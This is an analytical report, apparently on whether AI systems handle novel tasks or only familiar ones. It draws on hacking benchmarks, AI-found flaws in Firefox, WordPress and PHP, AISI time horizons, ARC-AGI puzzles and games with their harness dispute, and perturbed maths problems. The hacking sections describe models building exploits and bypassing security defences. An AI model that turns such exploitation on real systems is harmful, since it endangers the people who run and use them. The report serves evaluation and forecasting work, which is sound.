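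With a two-hour limit and standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13.4%). GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and no other model exploited more than 15. When the team repeated the successful attacks with defences on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. The bypasses the team describes were largely published techniques that the agents adapted to particular flaws.

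One case is harder to explain by familiarity. An automated system reported a flaw in V8 in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's training data ended. The input supplied to GPT-5.4 caused only a harmless error in the normal version of the program. GPT-5.4 identified the underlying flaw and built a complete attack, but the attack failed when the defences were turned back on.

The strict scoring also leaves out some discoveries. Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden string 69 more times, and GPT-5.5 90 more times, by exploiting a flaw other than the one supplied. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it decided that the supplied flaw was useless and searched the program for another. The model may have already known about some of these flaws because the software was old, so they may not all be discoveries. But the agents widened their search without being asked to, which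 the agents in Wiz's tests often failed to do.

Later models score much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results, with the safeguards against misuse switched off:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the usual time limit, so better models explain only part of the gain since the first scores. The highest achievable score is well below 100%, because many of the flaws cannot lead to a full attack. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that 60–70% of them probably can, which would mean Astra exploited roughly two thirds of the exploitable flaws.

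ExploitBench covers 41 older flaws in V8. OpenAI built the newer version, with 20 flaws, because models might have learned about the older ones in training. Astra's score is 61 points lower on the newer flaws, but such contamination is only one possible reason. The older set contains flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected to be exploitable, while some of the newer ones may not be. The newer test also requires attacks on official releases of Chrome. Sol's score of 5.5% is partly due to a 300-turn limit, and it scored 11.5% in a similar set-up where it hit fewer limits.

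Comparing the two models on the newer flaws avoids most of these problems. Astra's score was more than three times even the 11.5% figure, so its progress was not limited to flaws that could have been in its training data. It also discovered and used two zero-days during the test. However, on Irregular's challenges built on real systems, which have no planted flaws, Astra failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none in the top tier.

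### The Firefox flaws

Tests like these use flaws that someone has already found. Agents have also found previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, whose code is heavily inspected. Early in 2026, work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in one release. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then identified 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 that April.

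Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 180 high-severity flaws, 80 moderate and 11 low. Of the flaws Mozilla has made public, one was 15 years old and another was 20. Mozilla generally rates a flaw by the kind of crash it causes, without trying to exploit it, so a high rating does not mean that anyone has built an attack. An attacker usually needs several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of defence.

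Mozilla's engineers found no category of flaw that people can discover and the model can't, and none that an elite human researcher couldn't have discovered. The 271 flaws were therefore known kinds of error in places where nobody had noticed them. This is weaker evidence about the model's limits than it seems, because Mozilla's system confirms many flaws with a tool that detects known kinds of memory error and might miss a new kind.

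In the logs, agents also worked from known patterns. They repeatedly tried a type of attack that human researchers had reported in recent years, but failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to block all attacks of that type. Defenders can thus sometimes make knowledge of familiar attacks useless without finding every flaw.

The jump from 22 flaws to 271 overstates the improvement in discovery because Mozilla had built a much better harness in the meantime. It ran many copies of the model in parallel, and had each one search a particular file and run code to check the flaws it suspected. Epoch AI points out that spending also rose sharply. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organizations using Mythos Preview to secure their software. At 21 notable organizations, the number of high and critical flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in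 April and 262% above it in May, but earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

Results from curl, a very widely audited library for transferring data, support this caution. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that the model was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that its advance in finding them is uncertain. The model was useful partly because it could check a suspected flaw by building an attack, which saved people from chasing false alarms.

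### WordPress and PHP

Two later cases involved software that runs a large share of the web. In the first, Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra examine a clean copy of WordPress, a program for building websites. According to CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks*, he told the model to avoid change logs and comparisons with other versions, which could have revealed a flaw. He adapted his prompt from one written for difficult mathematical problems.

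The model found two flaws that together let an outsider take control of a site. WordPress released a fix on July 17, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports, and attackers later began using the flaws. One of them was an SQL injection, in which a website mistakes text from a visitor for a command to its database. Introductory courses on web security cover this error, but the model found an instance that people had overlooked and worked out a complicated way to use it to take control of the site.

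The second case became public on October 21, when the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by nearly 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. An attacker could have used the flaws to take over a server without a password. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the security company Calif with finding one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz with finding both independently. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) also says AI found the flaws first. The audits involved a Google model as well as OpenAI's. People chose the target and worked with the models, so no agent found the flaws on its own.

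The flaws had existed for decades, but showing that an attacker could use them took what Wiz called "an exceptionally complex chain of steps" (quoted in Sabin, 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*). *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (Tom's Hardware) describes a two-year-old bug that had stumped developers and that researchers using AI turned into working attacks in two weeks. Both accounts could be right if the error was decades old and developers first noticed its symptoms two years ago. In that case, part of the achievement was recognizing that a known malfunction was dangerous. Sabin does not describe either flaw as a new kind of error, and the novelty seems to be mostly in the steps that turned the errors into an attack.

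### Known kinds of error in new places

These cases are partly familiar and partly novel. SQL injection is a textbook error, but nobody had reported this one in WordPress. The model could look for a known kind of error, but it had to find where the error was and how an attacker could reach it. It makes more sense to ask separately whether the kind of error, its location and the route to an attack are new than to label the whole case familiar or novel.

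Agents in Wiz's tests lacked judgement about where to look for flaws, but large-scale search can replace much of that judgement. Mozilla's harness assigned each copy of the model a file, so no agent had to decide where in Firefox to begin. A forecast based on how well one agent explores would have underestimated what hundreds of narrow searches could find.

The harm a flaw can cause doesn't depend on whether the error is original. The PHP flaws were critical because so many servers run PHP and an attacker needed no password. Agents that never invent a new kind of attack could still cause great damage by finding known kinds of errors that people have overlooked.

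The supply of overlooked errors may not last, however. Mozilla argues that the flaws in a program like Firefox are finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. If that is right, attackers will need more novel methods against well-maintained software, and the curl result may be an early sign. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, which would let new errors go unnoticed. Much software also has nobody to search it for flaws or install the fixes.

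Current tests can't measure how well agents would find a new kind of error, because a test built from past flaws contains only kinds that someone has already recognized. CyberGym and most of ExploitGym also concentrate on memory errors, which software can detect automatically. They leave out business logic flaws, which cause no crash and which agents consistently missed in the study by Bouchari and colleagues.

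### Time horizons and token budgets

AISI tracks progress in hacking by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate.

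In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing about 5.9-fold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

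Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The figure is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks. The latest horizons are much less certain. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. For more than half of the tasks, the times are experts' estimates rather than measurements. Because AISI doesn't sort the tasks by familiarity, a longer horizon could mean that models are better at discovery or just that they make fewer mistakes in a long series of standard steps.

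AISI allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task. Without this cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In its simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects larger budgets to raise performance further. Recent models benefit disproportionately from additional tokens.

The trend would therefore be steeper at a larger budget. Suppose two hypothetical models are released a year apart and have horizons of 10 and 60 minutes under a small budget. The horizon has grown sixfold, so it doubled about every 4.6 months. If a larger budget raises the same models' horizons to 12 and 180 minutes, the growth is fifteenfold and the doubling time is about 3.1 months.

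ExploitGym shows the same pattern with time instead of tokens. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

A fixed token budget can distort the familiar–novel gap in a similar way. Exploration uses tokens on dead ends, so an agent may finish a familiar task within the budget but run out partway through a novel one. The tester then records a lack of ability when the agent only needed more tokens. If newer models make better use of long searches, tests with a small fixed budget will underestimate their ability on novel tasks more with each generation, and the measured gap could grow while the real one shrinks. AISI does not report whether novel tasks benefit more from a larger budget than familiar ones do, so this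 bias is plausible but nobody has measured it yet.

Testing at several budgets would help. A score that stays flat as the budget grows, like that of Opus 4.6, suggests that the model lacks some ability, while a rising score means that the test stopped too early. The largest budget matters most for forecasting attacks, because an attacker could spend on one program what a tester has to spread over the whole test. GPT-5.5's runs on ExploitGym, for example, cost about $35 per flaw, or some $31,000 for all 898.

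## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games

Hacking tests are awkward for studying novelty because an agent needs a lot of specialist knowledge before it reaches anything new. François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests require much less. The solver needs only the kind of knowledge a young child has, such as that objects persist and bump into each other. Each puzzle or game has its own rules, which the solver must discover. Chollet released the first set of puzzles in 2019 alongside his theory that intelligence is how efficiently one acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the tests.

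ARC-AGI has three versions so far. AI systems scored very poorly on each at first and very well later. Either models got better at handling novelty or the tests stopped being novel, and the evidence differs between the puzzles and the games.

### The puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each at most 30 squares wide and 30 high. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, each first grid has several grey shapes on a black background, and the second is identical except that the largest shape is red. The solver then gets another grid of grey shapes and should colour the largest shape red. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a real ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

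Computers were bad at ARC-AGI puzzles for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition score was 53.5%, thanks to *test-time training*, in which a model trains briefly on a puzzle's examples before answering.

The biggest jump came that December, from outside the competition. Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, had scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing. Reasoning before answering closed most of the gap within months, after years of scaling up models that answered immediately had done little to close it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the latest models that answer immediately still did poorly in March 2026.

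*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder set of puzzles in the same format. These puzzles combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. In another invented example, a strip along the top of the grid pairs three small symbols with three colours, and each grey shape below it contains one of the symbols. The solver has to colour each shape according to the strip and then move it to the edge of the grid that has the same colour. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training could solve all of them.

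The winning score on the annual competition's hidden puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% mark for the grand prize, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names Yi-Chia Chen as the winner. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, and commercial models improved sooner. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system from the startup Poetiq that has a model repeatedly improve its own answers. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq reached 75% later that month with a newer model, though on public puzzles. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on hidden puzzles.

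### New puzzles of a familiar type

*ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) summarizes ARC Prize's December 2025 warning that models were overfitting to its puzzles through their knowledge of the format. Hidden test puzzles guard against the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorizes details of the training problems, but these hidden puzzles were very similar in kind to the public ones. A developer could have a model invent and solve more such puzzles, check the answers automatically, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. A hidden puzzle would then be new to the model but similar to many it had practised.

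ARC Prize believes that this has happened, intentionally or not. Its main evidence is that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code without being told it, which shows that the model had been trained on ARC data but not how much this helped. The competition is better evidence that the method works, because NVIDIA's winning team in 2025 combined test-time training with synthetic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues likewise found that practice on half of a set of reasoning problems raised scores on the other half.

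Some systems with almost no general knowledge can also solve a fair number of the puzzles. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard after training from scratch. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. A moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weak evidence that a system can handle novel tasks in general.

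The progress of general-purpose models means more, because they weren't built only for puzzles. But *ARC-AGI-3* argues that these models reason well only where their training covers the subject and software can check the answers. Software could always check answers to ARC puzzles, and training came to cover the puzzles once enough developers took an interest in them.

### Games without instructions

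ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a way to select a square. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The game changes only when the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go".

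In a game called cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The top left of the screen shows a pattern. The player has to discover what both keys do, guess that the pattern is the target, and work out which way to turn the container before each dip.

Every game has several levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned in earlier levels. To rule out lucky wins, ARC Prize had a program play at random for a million moves and required that it never beat a level after the first.

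Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are hidden, with 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for the annual competition. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every hidden one, which gave developers plenty to practise on. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and are designed to work differently, so practice on the public games should help less.

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that for each game, at least two of ten members of the public finished every level on their first encounter with it, not that a typical person can finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

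### How action efficiency becomes a score

ARC Prize scores action efficiency level by level. Let *h* be the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, and *a* the agent's number. Then:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 20, the agent scores 25%. If it needed 100, it would score 1%, but in practice ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions, so a completed level is worth at least 4%. The agent gets a little extra credit for beating the human baseline and scores nothing on a level it doesn't complete. Only moves in the game count as actions, and there is no limit on how long the agent can think between them.

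Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes only the first three of five levels can score at most 6/15, or 40%, however efficiently it plays.

These rules make low scores hard to interpret. An agent could make some progress in every five-level game and still score only 0.5%, if it completed just the first level of each and took about 3.7 times as many actions as people need to do so.

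Squaring can also make steady improvement look sudden. An agent that completes every level with four times the human number of actions scores about 6%. If each of the next two models halves the number of actions, the score rises to 25% and then to 100%. The efficiency gain is the same both times, but the score rises by 19 points and then by 75. Forecasters would do better to track the share of levels completed and the number of actions separately.

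### Nine months of scores

The best scores on the hidden games rose from below 1% to above 80% between March and December 2026. The table shows selected results with ARC Prize's *standard harness*, which gives every model the same minimal set-up.

| When reported (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
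| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The first two scores are not strictly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation changed its prompt around then to explicitly invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The new wording may explain some of the rise from 0.5% to 1.5%, but it hardly explains the later gains. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

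The December figures come from Faisal's account of the competition results, which also gives 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. Since the human baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, a model can score well below 100% and still beat the average person. GPT-6 Astra probably did at 62.7%, because people averaged an estimated 48% and the hidden games are harder than the public ones.

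The games could have become familiar, as the puzzles apparently did. ARC Prize warns that a developer could train a model on large numbers of synthetic games in the same style. Its post on Astra does not discuss whether OpenAI did this, and outsiders cannot easily check. There is some evidence of more general ability. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed and beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel to a well-known game, so beating it is much weaker evidence that a model can work out unknown rules than success on the hidden games.

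### Three ways to misunderstand a game

Earlier in the year, the models made quite basic mistakes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI tools compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

The most common problem was that a model saw what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the target pattern, and it scored 0%.

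Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as the arcade game Breakout. Models likened other games to Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. Familiar patterns made performance on a novel task worse, which is a clear case of what *Look Before You Leap* calls premature exploitation.

The third problem was winning a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model, now more confident in its mistaken theory, never recovered.

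The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 listed many theories, sometimes including the right one, without committing to any. In ar25, a game based on mirror images, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The normal test did not return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so its descriptions came from a separate run in which it was encouraged to explain itself. They may not match its reasoning during the scored games.

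Models with nearly identical scores therefore had different weaknesses. A model that commits to an idea too early needs to test it first, while one that never commits needs to act on its ideas.

### What Astra did differently

GPT-6 Astra recorded what it saw in compact notes that resembled a small programming language. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives examples from a game in which the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms. Astra noted each control's position and effect, each mechanism's current length, and the order in which to extend or shorten the mechanisms. These notes link each action to a purpose, which Opus 4.7 failed to do in cd82.

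Opus 5 had done this before Astra. In July, it wrote equations for reflections, behaviour that testers had not seen before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

Astra also needed few actions. When the harness preserved its reasoning, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it finished a level in slightly less than half the human number of actions. The leading models either failed to understand a game or understood it and then played about as efficiently as people do, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions even when it won, because it would have to explore more. Squaring may therefore matter less for these models than the formula suggests, and their scores may mostly reflect how many levels they understand.

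In another set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own code. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added rules for combat, a model of how the patrols moved, and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so the comparison with people isn't fair, but agents usually have such tools at work.

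Astra could learn a new game from few actions, but only with a great deal of computing. Running it on the 55 hidden games cost $18,817 in its best configuration, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### The harness dispute

GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could keep only its visible notes and 99.9% when the harness preserved its reasoning between moves. OpenAI had complained about this difference in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%.

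OpenAI's models reason privately before each answer, and ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after every move. Sol could see only its past moves and brief notes about them, so it had to work out much of the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square the record could hold at most 42 grids, while level 6 of one public game alone takes people about 50 actions.

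OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, *compaction*, summarized old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output as before. OpenAI argued that its products use these settings, and that a test without them doesn't measure the model as people use it. News coverage compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, which came from the harder hidden games.

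ARC Prize used a common harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It also thought that a truly general system shouldn't need special help with a new task, and it worried about harness designers putting their own understanding of the games into the software. An early experiment showed that such help can be narrow. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another.

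Chollet conceded part of OpenAI's argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepting general-purpose settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that different settings could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported settings and costs. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, the standard one and a *provider adapter*, which uses each company's own features for managing long conversations.

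The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels of reasoning effort. This table compares the two harnesses at the same level:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, extra reasoning made almost no difference. With the standard harness, the model scored more than three times as high at maximum effort as at low effort, as one would expect if it had to figure out the game again at each move. Strangely, it did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it then wrote more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness kept. Preserved reasoning doesn't seem to fully explain the adapter's advantage. With reasoning switched off (the last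 row), there should have been little to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by 61 points, so better handling of long conversations probably mattered a lot.

The July score of 7.8% was therefore a poor measure of how well Sol could handle unknown rules, because much of the difficulty was remembering what it had already learned. Some of the spring failures may have had the same cause, since a model that loses the reasoning behind its moves will struggle to turn observations into a plan. But memory can't explain everything, because Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness too.

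The adapter scores are more useful for forecasting what agents will do in the real world, because companies and attackers will use whatever settings work best. The standard scores are better for tracking progress over time and comparing companies, as long as readers don't take them as the limit of what a model can do.

### Harnesses built for the games

Developers have gone much further with harnesses designed for ARC-AGI-3. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that wrote 734 scripts across the 25 public games. The agent used PRO-LONG, a method that keeps a game's history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. Strands cites research in which two more specialized harnesses, WorldModeler and Schema, had similar scores but used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many tokens. NVIDIA reports a perfect score on the same 25 games, with all 183 levels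 completed. Developers can make gains like these without training a new model, because a harness doesn't change the model's weights.

One of these designs addresses the problem of an agent winning a level for the wrong reason. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that rates its confidence in every memory entry from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed). It reviews its strategy after each completed level and each loss. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, the harness scored 20.5% on the public games with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The model had scored 0.4% on the hidden games at launch, but the two sets differ in difficulty, so not all of this gain is due to the harness.

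High scores on the public games are weak evidence. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Developers can also study these games for months, after which the games are no longer novel to them.

The competition is more informative, because its games are hidden from entrants. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Its leading entry in June used a small open model that played by writing and running Python code, an approach that ARC Prize (2026) compares to the Duke harness. If the final entry worked similarly, a design that had failed on some games in early tests transferred to many unseen ones. The developers still knew what sort of game to expect, so a good result doesn't show that their system could handle other kinds of novel task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* states that the $700,000 grand prize for this part of the competition requires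 a score of 100%. Nobody has won it.

### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize does not consider Astra's results proof of human-level general intelligence. The games are small, every action has a predictable effect, and each level has a fixed goal. Most real work has none of these features. After testing Astra, the foundation wrote that it was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

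Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will test what the organizers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. That would be another kind of novelty. Players of the games aren't told the rules, but the designers know the solutions and can confirm that people can find them. In a test of invention, the designers have to judge ideas they may not have thought of, and the right human baseline is less obvious.

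## Known problems with the details changed

Building new games is expensive, and outsiders can't be sure how new they are to a given model. A cheaper method is to take a problem that a model already solves, change it so that a memorized answer or method fails, and compare the scores before and after. The original problem is a control, because the two versions cover the same subject in nearly the same words. If the score falls, familiarity may explain part of the original success.

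### Two kinds of change

Some changes leave the method of solution valid, while others require a different method. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered problems from American high school competitions. One of these problems is to find the probability that three people, picked at random from ten at a round table, are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick the three. In ten of these, the seats are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

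In an invented variant, twelve people sit at the table. There are 220 ways to pick three, of which 12 are consecutive, so the answer is 12/220, or 3/55. A model that has memorized the method gets this right, unlike one that has memorized only "1/12".

Huang and colleagues changed the problem more deeply. In their version, the three people present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit together, which has a probability of 1/12, but the one in the middle must also present second. This happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten failures, it worked out that the three had to sit together but ignored the order and answered 1/12.

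OMEGA divides its mathematics problems into three classes: larger instances of a known type, combinations of known skills, and problems that need a different approach. The table with twelve people belongs to the first class. The ordered version arguably belongs to the second, since it combines a standard question about seating with one about order. A model that handles larger instances may still fail on problems that need a different approach, and an average over all three classes would hide this.

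### New names and numbers

Language models at first struggled badly when a problem's details changed but the method for solving it still worked. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 variants. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range of scores on the variants. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names did.

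The team suggests contamination as one explanation, which is plausible. But all 21 models answered the same 100 original questions, so their results are not independent evidence. If those questions were slightly easier than the variants, most models would appear contaminated. The team limited this risk by choosing new numbers from similar ranges. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the variation in scores as a sign of fragility. They divided the variants into 50 sets of 100, and the small model Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. But random errors could produce a spread like this. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points. The spread would be smaller if some questions were reliably easy for the model.

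The largest drops, up to 65%, came from adding a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In an invented example, Maria buys 12 red pencils and 8 blue ones, three of the blue pencils are shorter than the rest, and the question is how many pencils she bought. A model that subtracts the three short pencils has made a mistake, but school problems rarely include useless information, so a pupil might also assume the clause was there for a reason. One can't tell how much of the drop is specific to language models without testing pupils on the same questions.

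By early 2025, changing the numbers in a problem lowered models' scores much less than it once had. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which changing the numbers in competition problems cut scores by 58% to 80% in relative terms. The best model in that study was GPT-4. When Huang and colleagues tested changes that left the original solution method valid, no model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI lost more than 6.1 percentage points, and o1-mini gained slightly.

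Rewording a question is an even milder change, but the results can be hard to interpret. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o rewrite 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When the rewritten questions described the key terms instead of naming them, the average accuracy of six older models fell by 7.0 points. Reddy and Karmakar interpret the drop as a sign of memorization.

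There are several reasons for doubt. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on plain paraphrases than on the originals, perhaps because it had written the paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored only 29% on the originals, close to guessing, which suggests a fault in the test set-up. The paper's breakdown by subject implies an average drop of 11.5 points instead of 7.0. Law had one of the two largest drops, but indirect descriptions may have made some legal questions ambiguous, because their exact wording matters.

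### Changes that break the method

Deeper changes greatly lowered the scores of even the best models of early 2025. For *MATH-Perturb*, twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each of 279 problems from the highest difficulty level of the MATH collection. Both versions stayed as close as possible to the original wording, but the original solution method still worked only on the simple version, not on the hard one. The table shows five of the 18 models. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

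| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version | Drop from original to hard | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.9% | 41.9% | 26.5% | 15.4 points | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 27.6 points | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% | 21.1 points | 3.7 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 15.4 points | 2.7 |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 15.8 points | 4.5 |

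The weakest model in the table and the two strongest reasoning models lost almost the same number of points, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much a model relies on memory. o1-mini has the highest odds ratio, mainly because it missed only 16 of the original problems. OpenAI released o1-mini only about four months after GPT-4o, and it scored higher on the hard versions than GPT-4o did on the originals.

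The obvious objection is that the hard versions are more difficult. Huang and colleagues accept this, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that they are more complex to solve. They often use more complicated mathematical objects, such as a polynomial of higher degree. In OMEGA's terms, some of these are larger instances of a known type, which would be harder for anyone.

The team therefore examined 20 errors on problems where the model had solved an easier version, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization. In these cases, the model assumed that the old conditions still held or applied the old technique without checking that it still worked. The other errors were ordinary ones, such as miscalculations or missed cases. With only 20 cases, o1-mini's true share could easily be 20% or 60%.

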